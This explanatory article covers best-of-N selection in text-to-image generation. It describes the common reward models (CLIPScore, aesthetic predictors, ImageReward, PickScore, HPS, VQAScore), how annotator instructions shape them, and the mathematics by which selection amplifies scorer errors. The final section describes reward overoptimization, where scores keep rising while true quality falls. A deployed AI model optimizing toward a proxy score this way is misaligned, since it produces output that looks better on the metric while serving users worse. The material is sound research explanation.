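# How the choice of reward model biases best-of-N selection in image generation

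## How best-of-N selection works in image generation

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into an image. Generation starts from random numbers, so the same prompt can produce a different image on every run, and some fit the prompt better than others. In best-of-N selection, a system generates N candidate images for one prompt, scores each with a second program (the scorer), and delivers the one with the highest score. The scorer is often a reward model, a network trained to predict how much people would like an image or how well the image fits its prompt. Because users see only the selected image, a feature that the scorer overrates tends to appear more often in the images they get.

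### From random noise to an image

Most research on selection uses diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Developers mix noise into real pictures and train the network to remove it. To make a new picture, the sampler (the procedure that runs the network) begins with an array of pure noise and cleans it up in small steps. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gives the step for a flow model, here in lighter notation:

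x_next = x + (t_next − t) · v(x, t, c)

In this formula, x is the current noisy image, c is the prompt in numerical form, and t is the time, which runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (finished image). The network v estimates the direction between the noisy image and the average of all the clean images that could have produced it. At first that average is blurry, and the early steps determine only the broad layout. Later steps add detail as fewer clean images remain possible. In most systems, x is a compressed version of the picture, and a separate decoder network converts it to pixels at the end.

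This procedure can be deterministic once the starting noise is drawn, so *FlowOpt* (2025) treats the whole process as a single function that takes starting noise and a prompt and returns an image. The seed, an integer that a user or program gives to the random number generator, determines the starting noise. It also determines any fresh noise that some samplers add between steps. The same seed therefore produces the same image when the model, prompt and sampler settings are held constant.

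The random seed strongly affects how a generated image looks. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) tested 1,024 seeds on more than 22,000 prompts with two generators, producing about 46 million images in all. A classifier trained on a sample of these images could identify the seed behind a new image more than 99.9% of the time. Some seeds tended to produce grayscale images or images with borders, whatever the prompt, and the seed largely determined the main object's position and size.

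Layout in turn affects whether the image matches the prompt. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate images of four objects of various kinds in various settings, with 480 images for each of five seeds. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, then counted the objects. The best seed gave the right count in 41.0% of images and the worst in 28.3%. Some seeds spread the objects over the frame in a loose grid, which leaves room for all four, while others crowd them into a small area, where objects go missing.

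A fixed list of good seeds may not help across varied prompts. Karthik, Roth and colleagues (2023), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again*, compared ten seeds on a broad mix of prompts and found almost identical averages, between 77.9% and 78.5% on a measure of fit to the prompt. This is probably compatible with the earlier finding, since a layout that suits four coins may not suit a portrait. Best-of-N selection doesn't need such a list, because it generates images from arbitrary seeds and chooses among the resulting images for each prompt.

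Unlike diffusion models, autoregressive image models build a picture out of discrete tokens from a learned vocabulary of image fragments. They draw each token at random from probabilities that depend on the prompt and the tokens so far. The first DALL-E, presented in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021), generated a 32 × 32 grid of 1,024 tokens one after another. A newer model, Infinity, goes from coarse to fine in 13 scales and produces all the tokens of a scale at once. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) point out that a search can branch off from a half-finished autoregressive image and reuse the computation already done. Plain best-of-N doesn't do this. It needs only N finished images, so it applies to diffusion and autoregressive models in the same way.

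### The selection rule

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write the rule in one line:

x* = argmax r(x_i, c), over the candidates x_1, …, x_N

The scorer r takes an image and the prompt c and returns a number, and argmax selects the candidate with the highest number. Suppose the prompt is "four red cups left of a plate" and N = 4. The system runs the generator once with each of four seeds, which gives a candidate pool of four images. The scores below are made up for two hypothetical scorers.

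| Seed | What the image shows | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three red cups left of a plate | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Four red cups, one of them on the plate | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Four red cups left of a plate, in flat light | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 4 | Five red cups left of a plate, in warm evening light | 0.83 | 0.35 |

With scorer A, the user receives an image of five cups in attractive light, and with scorer B, an image of the four cups specified in the prompt. The generator, seeds and pool are the same in both cases. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding 10 to every number in a column would not change the choice.

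A scorer can pick a correct image only if the pool contains one. If the generator gets a prompt right with probability p on each independent draw, a pool of N images contains at least one correct image with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Li and colleagues measured 29.2% accuracy for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on test prompts that asked for four objects. At that rate, ten candidates would include at least one with the correct count about 97% of the time. The cups prompt also specifies a colour and a position. If those requirements lowered p to 5%, ten candidates would include a correct image only 40% of the time. An average such as 29.2% can also include prompts that the model almost never gets right, and a larger pool helps little with those.

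Selection can return only what the generator already produces. In *LogicRank* (2022), the researchers usually generated 200 images per statement with the small model DALL-E mini, but for one statement none of the images were usable, so they had to rank images made for a different statement. Karthik and colleagues list written text, exact spatial relations, counting and very long prompts as cases where selection still failed, although it improved counting on average.

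A fair experiment needs a judge, a person or model separate from the generator and the scorer, to evaluate the selected image. If the scorer is also the judge, the result is almost guaranteed to look good, because the image was picked for its high score. Karthik and colleagues therefore selected images from pools of ten with ImageReward, a scorer trained on human preferences, and judged them with TIFA, which has a model answer questions about the image. They then swapped the two. Selection by ImageReward raised the TIFA score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 71.6% to just over 80%. They also collected 5,093 comparisons from 68 volunteers, who mostly found the selected images more faithful to the prompt than the output of competing methods.

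The computation used in selection is usually measured by the number of function evaluations (NFE), which counts how many times the generator network runs. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, used 30 evaluations per image with the generator FLUX.1-dev, so 128 candidates took 3,840 NFE. Infinity needs 13 evaluations per image, so 195 candidates take 2,535 NFE. The amount of arithmetic in one evaluation varies between networks, and Riise and colleagues warn against using NFE to compare model families directly. NFE also leaves out the scorer's computation. In tests by Riise and colleagues, a light scorer took 14 milliseconds per image and a large vision-language model took 500, compared with the 800 that Infinity needed to generate the image.

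### Selection, training and noise optimisation

The same scorers have two other uses, and much of what researchers know about scorer bias comes from them. One is training, in which developers change the generator's weights so that its images score higher on average, commonly by reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues give the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected score minus β times a penalty. The penalty, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator's distribution of images has moved from that of a reference model, usually the original generator. A small β lets the generator move far from the reference model to raise its score. The new weights affect every later image, without a scorer running when the generator is used.

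Noise optimisation adjusts the starting noise and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The program computes how the score would change if each number in the noise array changed slightly, moves the noise in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. *ReNO* (2024) applies this to generators that finish an image in one step. With an ordinary multi-step generator, the calculation has to run backwards through the entire sampling process, which Ma and colleagues say usually takes too much time and memory. Noise optimisation also requires a scorer through which gradients can pass. Best-of-N selection needs only finished images and a score for each, so it works even with a commercial generator accessed through an API. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) used it to improve the output of DALL-E 3.

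The three uses of a scorer differ in how strongly they push images towards high scores. In selection, the unmodified generator makes every candidate from ordinary random noise. Ma and colleagues argue that selected images therefore stay within the distribution the generator has learned, whereas extensive training on a single scorer can collapse a generator's output into one high-scoring type of picture. Gradient steps on the noise, unless restrained, can likewise push it to values that a random draw would almost never produce. So a bias that appears under training or noise optimisation is good evidence of which way a scorer will shift a best-of-10 choice, but much weaker evidence of how far.

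### From reranking to search

Modern text-to-image systems have used selection from the start. Ramesh and colleagues drew 512 images per caption from DALL-E and ranked them with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions; they credited a 2019 paper by Razavi and colleagues for the idea. A year later, *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), which introduced the generator Parti, used 16 images per prompt and a different matching network. Later in 2022, *LogicRank* compared two scorers on a shared pool of images and observed that CLIP favoured the same images for different statements. These systems used reranking as a final step, but Karthik and colleagues made it the whole method, arguing that existing generators were more faithful to prompts than their single outputs suggested. They saw a marked gain with two candidates and smaller gains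 from each additional one.

In 2025 Ma and colleagues recast the task as a search over starting noise with two separate design choices, the scorer (which they call a verifier) and the algorithm that proposes candidates. Their "random search" algorithm is best-of-N. Two alternatives stay closer to images already found. One repeatedly tries small changes to the best noise so far, and the other adds noise back to half-finished images and keeps the most promising branches. Treating the scorer as a separate variable made it natural to change it while holding the generator and the algorithm fixed.

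### Three benchmarks

Three sets of test prompts recur in these experiments, each with a different kind of judge. DrawBench, from *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), has about 200 prompts in 11 categories and is designed to cover a broad range. Originally, 25 human raters per category compared sets of eight images from two generators and chose which set had higher quality and which better represented the caption. Later studies often replace the raters with automatic scores. Ma and colleagues, for instance, had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash grade each image on five aspects, including accuracy and originality. Interpreting a DrawBench result therefore requires knowing who or what judged the images.

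T2I-CompBench mainly tests composition, meaning whether several objects appear with the right properties and in the right relations. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) extended it to 8,000 prompts in eight groups: colour, shape, texture, flat spatial relations, three-dimensional spatial relations, non-spatial relations such as "holding", number, and complex mixtures. The scoring method varies by group, and visual appeal hardly affects the scores. A question-answering model checks whether each object has its attribute, an object detector checks positions and counts, and larger multimodal models handle the rest.

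*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 553 prompts built from templates, such as "a photo of three dogs". They cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colour, position, and two objects with a colour each. An object detector finds the objects, simple geometry checks their positions, and CLIP classifies the colours. An image passes only if everything in the prompt is correct. At release, these results agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

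GenEval's automatic judge has become less reliable since then. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected over 23,000 human annotations on eight generators. It found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 75.4% by the automatic judge but 93.1% by human judgment. With more detailed versions of the prompts, the human score rose to 96.7%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. *EPIC* (2026) similarly reports that, of 227 images GenEval had marked wrong, GPT-5.5 judged 190 to be correct. Kamath and colleagues built a successor with 800 harder prompts that combine counts, attributes and relations, as the cups prompt does. By human judgment, the best generator they tested got only 35.8% of them entirely right.

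These errors can distort a comparison of scorers. GenEval's detector has a known weakness with overlapping objects of the same kind, which it may merge into one. A scorer that correctly picks an image of four overlapping cups can therefore be marked wrong, while a scorer that picks an image of four separate cups is marked right.

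## The scorers in common use and what each was trained to reward

The scorers in common use fall into five families that reward different qualities. CLIPScore measures how closely an image matches the prompt. Aesthetic predictors rate an image's looks without using the prompt. Preference scorers are trained on people's choices between images. Vision-language models answer questions about an image, and detector-based scorers check it against explicit rules.

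### CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed the score as a way to grade captions written by software. It uses CLIP, which consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers, also called an embedding), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length, 512 numbers in the version they used. The score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

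Here c is the text's vector, v is the image's vector, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Hessel and colleagues observed cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches these to the range 0 to 1 without changing the order of the candidates.

CLIP's developers trained it on 400 million images with captions from the web. Training raised the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each image and its own caption, and lowered it for mismatched pairs. A network can separate most such pairs by recognising the main subject, so CLIPScore mostly rewards images of the right things. Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of captions from an existing dataset, one correct and one with a single wrong noun, such as "bicycle" instead of "motorcycle". CLIPScore rated the correct caption higher 87.2%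 of the time.

That test compares several captions for one image, whereas best-of-N compares several images for one prompt. If every candidate shows cups and a plate, recognising the subject does little to help choose between them. CLIP also works on a copy of the image shrunk to 224 pixels on each side, which can erase fine details such as fingers or lettering.

### The LAION aesthetic predictor

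The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small model that takes CLIP's image vector and rates how good the image looks. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a linear estimator, which means it multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. It doesn't take the prompt as an input, so in the cups example it could give the highest score to the image of five cups in warm light, even though the user asked for four.

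The LAION aesthetic predictor was trained on two collections of human ratings, AVA for photographs and Simulacra for images generated from text, according to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023). In both, people rated images one at a time rather than choosing between two. Stable Diffusion's developers used the predictor to filter its training data, so the model had already learned from images that the predictor rated well.

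Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) found in *HPSv3* that the aesthetic predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, so they retrained it on 20,000 newly annotated images to select photographs for their own dataset.

### How preference scorers learn from choices

Preference scorers learn from records of which of two images a person chose for the same prompt. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Su and colleagues write it as

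P(x_w beats x_l) = σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In this formula, x_w is the image the person chose, x_l is the rejected one, c is the prompt and r is the scorer. Training minimises the loss

L = −log σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c))

averaged over all the recorded choices. The loss is small when the scorer already rates the chosen image well above the other, and large when it has them the wrong way round.

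Suppose an annotator compares two images from the cups example, one of four cups in flat light and one of five cups in warm evening light. A partly trained scorer gives them scores of 1.2 and 0.4, respectively. The annotator chooses the five cups because of the light. The scorer gave that choice a probability of σ(0.4 − 1.2) = σ(−0.8) = 0.31, so the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17. Training then adjusts the scorer's weights to raise the score of the five cups and lower that of the four. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.69 and the loss would fall to 0.37.

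The record shows which image won but not why. From this pair alone, the scorer could learn to reward warm light, five cups or any other feature of the winning image. Separating these explanations requires many varied pairs in which warm light and wrong counts often occur separately. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself, and scores from different scorers are not on a common scale.

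The papers on PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS instead state their loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded choice and the predicted one. Ma, Shui and colleagues show that this reduces to the same formula when the choice is clear. PickScore's version can also use ties. It sets the target for a tie at 50% for each image, so the loss reaches zero only when the two scores are equal.

### Five preference scorers and their data

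*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds its scorer on BLIP, a network for images and text. The scorer combines image and text features through cross-attention, which lets each part of one input draw on relevant parts of the other, and a small network turns the result into a score. The training prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public log of what people had typed into Stable Diffusion. Annotators from a professional company ranked four to nine images for each prompt, which gave 136,892 comparison pairs over 8,878 prompts. More than a third of these prompts were about people, and over a fifth of all the images had a body problem such as distorted or missing limbs, so the scorer had many examples from which it could learn to give malformed bodies lower scores.

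PickScore was trained on choices made by users of a free web app (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023, *Pick-a-Pic*). Users typed a prompt, saw two images, and clicked on the better one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The training set had 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. PickScore is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on these examples, and its score is the dot product of the text and image vectors multiplied by a learned constant. It matched the users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for friends and colleagues of the researchers, who had not written the prompts and didn't know what the users had in mind. Kirstain and colleagues also compared PickScore with the original CLIP and noticed that PickScore often gave the higher score to the more attractive image, sometimes at the expense of the prompt.

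HPSv2 is another fine-tuned CLIP. Wu and colleagues collected 798,090 choices on 433,760 images from 57 contractors without special training in art. They worried about style words in DiffusionDB prompts, 28.5% of which contained "artstation", the name of a website for artists, and 15.0% of which named the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. They had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences before generating any images. They also added ordinary photographs and their captions.

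MPS can score each of several qualities separately. For *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated 918,315 pairs of images on aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality, with three people rating each pair. To score an image for aesthetics, MPS compares a list of words such as "light", "color" and "clarity" with the words of the prompt, and uses the result to direct cross-attention towards the relevant part of the prompt. Anyone selecting images with MPS therefore has to decide which of the four scores to use, and that choice could change which image is selected.

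HPSv3 replaces CLIP with a much larger vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and adds a small network that outputs a score. Ma, Shui and colleagues collected 1.17 million comparisons and trained on about 1.5 million pairs in all:

- 652,000 new pairs, some of which included real photographs
- 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic
- 250,000 filtered pairs from HPSv2's data
- 150,000 choices by users of the commercial generator Midjourney
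- 120,000 pairs from ImageReward's data

HPSv3 thus partly reflects the preferences recorded in three earlier datasets. For each image, it predicts an average score and a spread, so that training can allow for uncertain labels. Predicting the spread raised accuracy on the new test set only from 76.3% to 76.9%. A CLIP model trained under the same conditions reached 63.5%, and most of HPSv3's advantage over it came from the larger backbone.

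### Accuracy on images from a single generator

Many of the training pairs compare images from different generators, including every pair of generated images in the HPSv2 data and 80% of pairs in the MPS data. Best-of-N selection compares images from one generator, which are usually closer in quality and harder to rank.

Wu and colleagues found that their annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 65.2% of the time when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. HPSv2 was 98.8% accurate on the first comparison and 72.0% accurate on the second. Its overall accuracy of 83.3% includes many easy pairs, so it probably ranks a candidate pool less accurately than that figure suggests.

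ImageReward's test set contains only Stable Diffusion images, so it is closer to the conditions of best-of-N, and the preference scorers are nearly equal in accuracy on it. In the comparison by Ma, Shui and colleagues, PickScore reached 61.6%, ImageReward 65.1%, HPSv2 65.7%, HPSv3 66.8% and MPS 67.5%. Two human annotators agree on about 65% of such pairs, so much of the remaining error may be disagreement between people, which a better network can't remove.

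### Instructions to the annotators

The developers of these datasets asked people to judge images by different criteria. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) compares their instructions. Users of the Pick-a-Pic app read "Click the image you personally prefer." HPSv2's annotators ranked images by a mixture of personal aesthetic appeal, match to the prompt and image quality. ImageReward's criteria were match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, with no mention of personal taste.

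In their full instructions, Wu and colleagues told annotators to put the more attractive and better-formed image first even if the other matched the prompt better. In their example, for a prompt about a cat with two horns, one image showed elf ears where the horns should be and the other was blurred and badly deformed, so the cat with elf ears ranked higher. Annotators were to decide by match to the prompt mainly when two images were similarly appealing. HPSv3's annotators were told "do not only consider the text and image correlation" and given a list of qualities that included fine detail and artistry.

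Under ImageReward's instructions, "fidelity and harmlessness are more important than image-text alignment" for most tasks, though an image that matched the prompt clearly better could still win if it was only slightly worse in the other respects. Xu and colleagues defined fidelity mainly as correct form, such as a unicorn having one horn, but the top grade on their fidelity scale also called for "beautiful and coordinated pictures". Looks could therefore influence the ranking through the fidelity grade as well.

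Such instructions reach the scorer through the loss. If a share p of annotators choose image 1 over image 2, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when

r_1 − r_2 = ln(p / (1 − p))

The two cups images show how the instructions given to annotators can make the same network rank the same pair of images in opposite orders. If the instructions put looks first, perhaps 70% of annotators choose the five cups in warm light, and the best-fitting scorer rates that image 0.85 higher than the correct one. If the instructions put the prompt first, perhaps only 20% choose it, and the best-fitting scorer rates it 1.39 lower. These percentages are invented for illustration. A scorer trained under the first instructions would pick the image with the wrong number of cups even though it predicted its annotators perfectly.

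A small experiment, which covered only faces, suggests that wording changes people's choices. Mannering and colleagues had 47 participants rank sets of four faces by either "image fidelity/quality" or "aesthetic preference". They told participants that AI had generated all the faces, although half were real photographs, and analysed how people ranked the two real ones in each set. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher under both instructions, but the tendency was stronger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). ImageReward's scores also rose less with a face's attractiveness than those of the four other preference scorers tested. That fits the explanation, though ImageReward also differs from the others in its network, prompts and images.

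Ma, Shui and colleagues trained the same network, the HPSv3 model, separately on three of the older datasets. The version trained on Pick-a-Pic predicted 70.6% of choices in the Pick-a-Pic test set, while the versions trained on ImageReward's and HPSv2's data each predicted 64.4%. Those two versions likewise did best on their own datasets' test sets. Each version had learned something particular to its own annotators and images. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the annotators' instructions, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, generators and annotators.

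The aesthetic predictor never sees the prompt. It did no better than random guessing on Pick-a-Pic, but it predicted 76.8% of choices on HPSv2's test set, more than ImageReward did. Annotators putting looks first and the large differences in quality between the generators in that set both probably contributed to the higher score.

The annotators' language may also matter. The instructions for both ImageReward and HPSv2 mention machine translation of the prompts and advise annotators to search online for terms they don't understand. An annotator who reads a rough translation can still judge an image's light and colour, but may miss a detail in the prompt.

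### Vision-language models as scorers

A vision-language model can score images without any training on human choices. Before it generates each token of an answer, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In VQAScore, as Abdel Magid and colleagues describe it, the model receives an image and the question "Does this figure show" followed by the prompt. The score is the probability that the answer is "Yes". An image with a probability of 0.9 ranks above one with 0.6, even though the model would answer "Yes" to both.

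Vision-language models are trained on large collections of images, questions and answers, and are rewarded for correctly describing what is visible. This gives them an advantage over CLIP on objects, counts and positions, but teaches them little about taste. Su and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a scorer by asking it "Is this a good image of" followed by the prompt. It agreed with ImageReward's annotators on only 56.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) likewise found vision-language models up to 10% worse than trained preference scorers at predicting human choices.

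A vision-language model's preferences can differ from people's in a consistent way. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences of Qwen2.5-VL with those of the people who used Pick-a-Pic. The model tended to favour coherent meaning and consistent style, and often gave little weight to prompt phrases such as "8k" or "hyper-detailed". People cared more about photographic realism, even when an image missed some details of the requested style. A vision-language model may therefore be the better scorer when the user wants exactly four cups, but the worse one when the user wants the most convincing photograph.

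The question given to these scorers specifies what to reward, as annotators' instructions do for scorers trained on human judgments, and a developer can change it without retraining the model. Kao and colleagues extend this by asking about each rule in a written list. Their score is a weighted sum of the probabilities of "yes" for each rule, and 256 human choices were enough to select the rules and set the weights.

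Generative scorers write out a verdict, sometimes after reasoning. One example is UnifiedReward, a fine-tuned vision-language model that Kao and colleagues list among the recent alternatives to a single predicted score. Selecting an image from verdicts takes more work than selecting the highest score. If the model compares two images at a time, a pool of eight candidates needs seven comparisons in a knockout tournament, or 28 if it compares every pair. If it grades each image on a short scale, several candidates may share the top grade, and the system needs a tie-breaking rule.

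### Detectors and fixed rules

GenEval's automatic judge, which combines an object detector with fixed rules, can also serve as a scorer. It would give 1 to a candidate that passes all its checks and 0 to one that fails any. If three of ten candidates pass, those three tie, so the system has to pick one at random or use another scorer.

This approach rewards objects that the detector can find and name, and the image's beauty does not affect the result. Because the detector is limited by its training examples, it may miss objects that are unusual or drawn in a very abstract style. The prompt must also be in a form that a program can convert into checks. GenEval's prompts follow templates, so they are easy to convert, but "a quiet morning after the party" would leave almost nothing to check.

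Some scorers need no training data. Abdel Magid and colleagues mention measures of image brightness and compressibility, and they used a similar measure as a neutral comparison in their experiments. These scorers reward only the property they calculate, so one that favours images that are hard to compress will reward random noise as well as fine texture.

### Scorers still in use in 2026

Researchers still use the older scorers. In 2026, Abdel Magid and colleagues audited CLIP, the LAION predictor, ImageReward, PickScore, HPS and VQAScore, which they described as widely used. Mannering and colleagues tested several of the same models, along with MPS, HPSv3 and HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2. The comparison by Kao and colleagues included CLIPScore, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward, while Su and colleagues used GenEval to judge selected images. The datasets are also still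 in use. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used the choices of 631 Pick-a-Pic users to build scorers for individual tastes. These are all research uses, so they don't show which scorers commercial image services run.

The weaknesses in the table are the ones to expect from each scorer's inputs and training.

| Scorer | Sees the prompt? | Training signal | Predictable weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Yes | 400 million web images with captions | Recognises the subject but may miss counts, positions and small details |
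| LAION aesthetic predictor | No | Ratings of single photographs and generated images | Can't detect a wrong image; leans towards oil paintings |
| ImageReward | Yes | 136,892 pairs ranked by paid annotators | A well-formed image can beat a more accurate one |
| PickScore | Yes | 583,747 choices and ties from app users | Reflects its users' taste, sometimes at the prompt's expense |
| HPSv2 | Yes | 798,090 choices (training and test), with looks ahead of prompt match | An attractive image can beat a more accurate one |
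| MPS | Yes | 918,315 pairs rated on four qualities | The result depends on which quality the user selects |
| HPSv3 | Yes | About 1.5 million pairs from several sources | Rewards polish; inherits tastes from older datasets |
| VQAScore | Yes | Images with questions and answers | Largely indifferent to looks |
| UnifiedReward | Yes | Fine-tuning of a vision-language model to judge images | Verdicts can tie or need many comparisons |
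| GenEval's checks | Yes, as a list of requirements | Detector training plus fixed rules | Pass or fail only; ignores looks and anything outside its rules |

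## How picking the highest score turns a scorer's errors into a bias

A scorer that slightly overrates warm light makes only a small error on any one image. But an image can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, so best-of-N selection tends to pick overrated images rather than average the errors out. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually overestimates what the item is worth. Overrated features such as warm light become more common among the selected images, and elementary probability is enough to calculate by how much.

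### The distribution of selected images

For a given prompt, let p(x) be the probability density with which the generator produces image x. Let s(x) be the image's score, and let F(s) be the fraction of the generator's images for that prompt that score s or lower. If no two images tie, best-of-N selection delivers image x with density

p_N(x) = N · F(s(x))^(N−1) · p(x)

The factor N appears because x can be any of the N candidates. The factor F(s(x))^(N−1) is the probability that the other N − 1 candidates all score lower. With N = 16, selection makes an image at the top of the scorer's range 16 times as likely, and an image with the median score about 2,000 times less likely. Two images with the same score get the same factor, however different they look. Selection therefore changes how common a feature is only if the feature is associated with higher or lower scores.

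The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the selected images from the generator's usual output is the average of log(p_N(x) / p(x)) over selected images. Without ties, it equals

log N − (N − 1)/N

To calculate the KL divergence of selected images from ordinary ones, we can replace each score with its percentile u = F(s). Ordinary images have percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, while selected images have the density N · u^(N−1). The average of log u under that density is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N−1)/N. With natural logarithms, this is 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. If the scorer produces no ties, the divergence depends only on the pool size N, and the scorer determines which images selection favors.

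*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is in general only an upper limit. In the paper's example, a generator has two equally likely outputs, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large N becomes. The divergence also levels off with pass-or-fail scorers such as GenEval's checks. If 30% of images pass, it levels off at log(1/0.3), or 1.20, because a larger pool makes no difference once it contains a passing image. The paper is about language models, but it cites later work by Mroueh that extends the limit to continuous outputs such as those of diffusion models.

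### Two worked examples

Suppose an image's score and the warmth of its colours are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, and the user doesn't care about warmth. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, images with score s have an average warmth of 0.3 · s. The selected image's expected score is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, so its expected warmth is 0.3 times that maximum.

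For the second example, suppose that half the candidates have a decorative border. Scores in each half are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the border adds 0.5 to the average. With N = 2, both candidates have a border a quarter of the time. Half the time only one has a border, and the bordered one scores higher with probability 0.638. The share of selected images with a border is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.638, or 57%. For larger N, calculating this share requires integrating the density above numerically.

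| N | Expected highest score | Shift in warmth (standard deviations) | Selected images with a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 57% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 63% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 71% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.70 | 77% |

A correlation of 0.3 means that warmth accounts for only 9% of the variance in the scores, which a developer could easily overlook. But at N = 64, more than three quarters of the selected images are warmer than the generator's average. Most of the shift comes early, with more warmth added in going from one candidate to four than from 16 to 64. The border's share also climbs slowly and would reach 95% only with a pool of more than a hundred million candidates. A user who receives a single image cannot notice either effect, because both show only across many images.

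The selected images may be warmer even if the scorer doesn't respond to warmth. If the generator's sharper images also tend to be warmer, a scorer that rewards only sharpness would select warmer images too. Users would see the same change, but the fix would be different.

### When a larger pool makes the images worse

In the normal-distribution example, selection also raises anything else that correlates positively with the score. If real quality has a correlation of 0.6 with the score, it rises by 1.41 standard deviations at N = 64, twice as much as warmth does. The images become both better and warmer, and no pool size makes them worse.

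Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a related result for a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. For each extra point of score, expected quality rises by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

of a point. If noise and quality vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind slows improvement but can't reverse it. A constant error does no harm at all, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

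Quality can fall only if some of the highest-scoring images are worse than the images ranked below them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A generator has five possible outputs, and two scorers each make a different mistake.

| Output | Probability | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
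| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Scorer B is right about those but overrates a, which is the worst output and also the most common. The probability that best-of-N selects a given output is P^N − Q^N, where P is the total probability of that output and all lower-scoring ones, and Q is the total probability of the lower-scoring ones alone. With scorer A, best-of-N selects e with probability 1 − 0.995^N, which is 4% at N = 8 and 99% at N = 1,024. The same formula can be used to calculate averages over all five outputs.

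| N | Average score from A | True quality with A | Average score from B | True quality with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With scorer A, selecting from a small pool improves quality because the pool usually contains b or c but seldom d or e. Quality peaks at N = 8. Larger pools more often include the rare overrated outputs, which then get selected, and at N = 1,024 the result is much worse than an unselected output. With scorer B, most pools of two already contain the overrated output, so selection lowers quality from the start. Scores rise under both scorers throughout, so the problem can't be detected from the scores alone.

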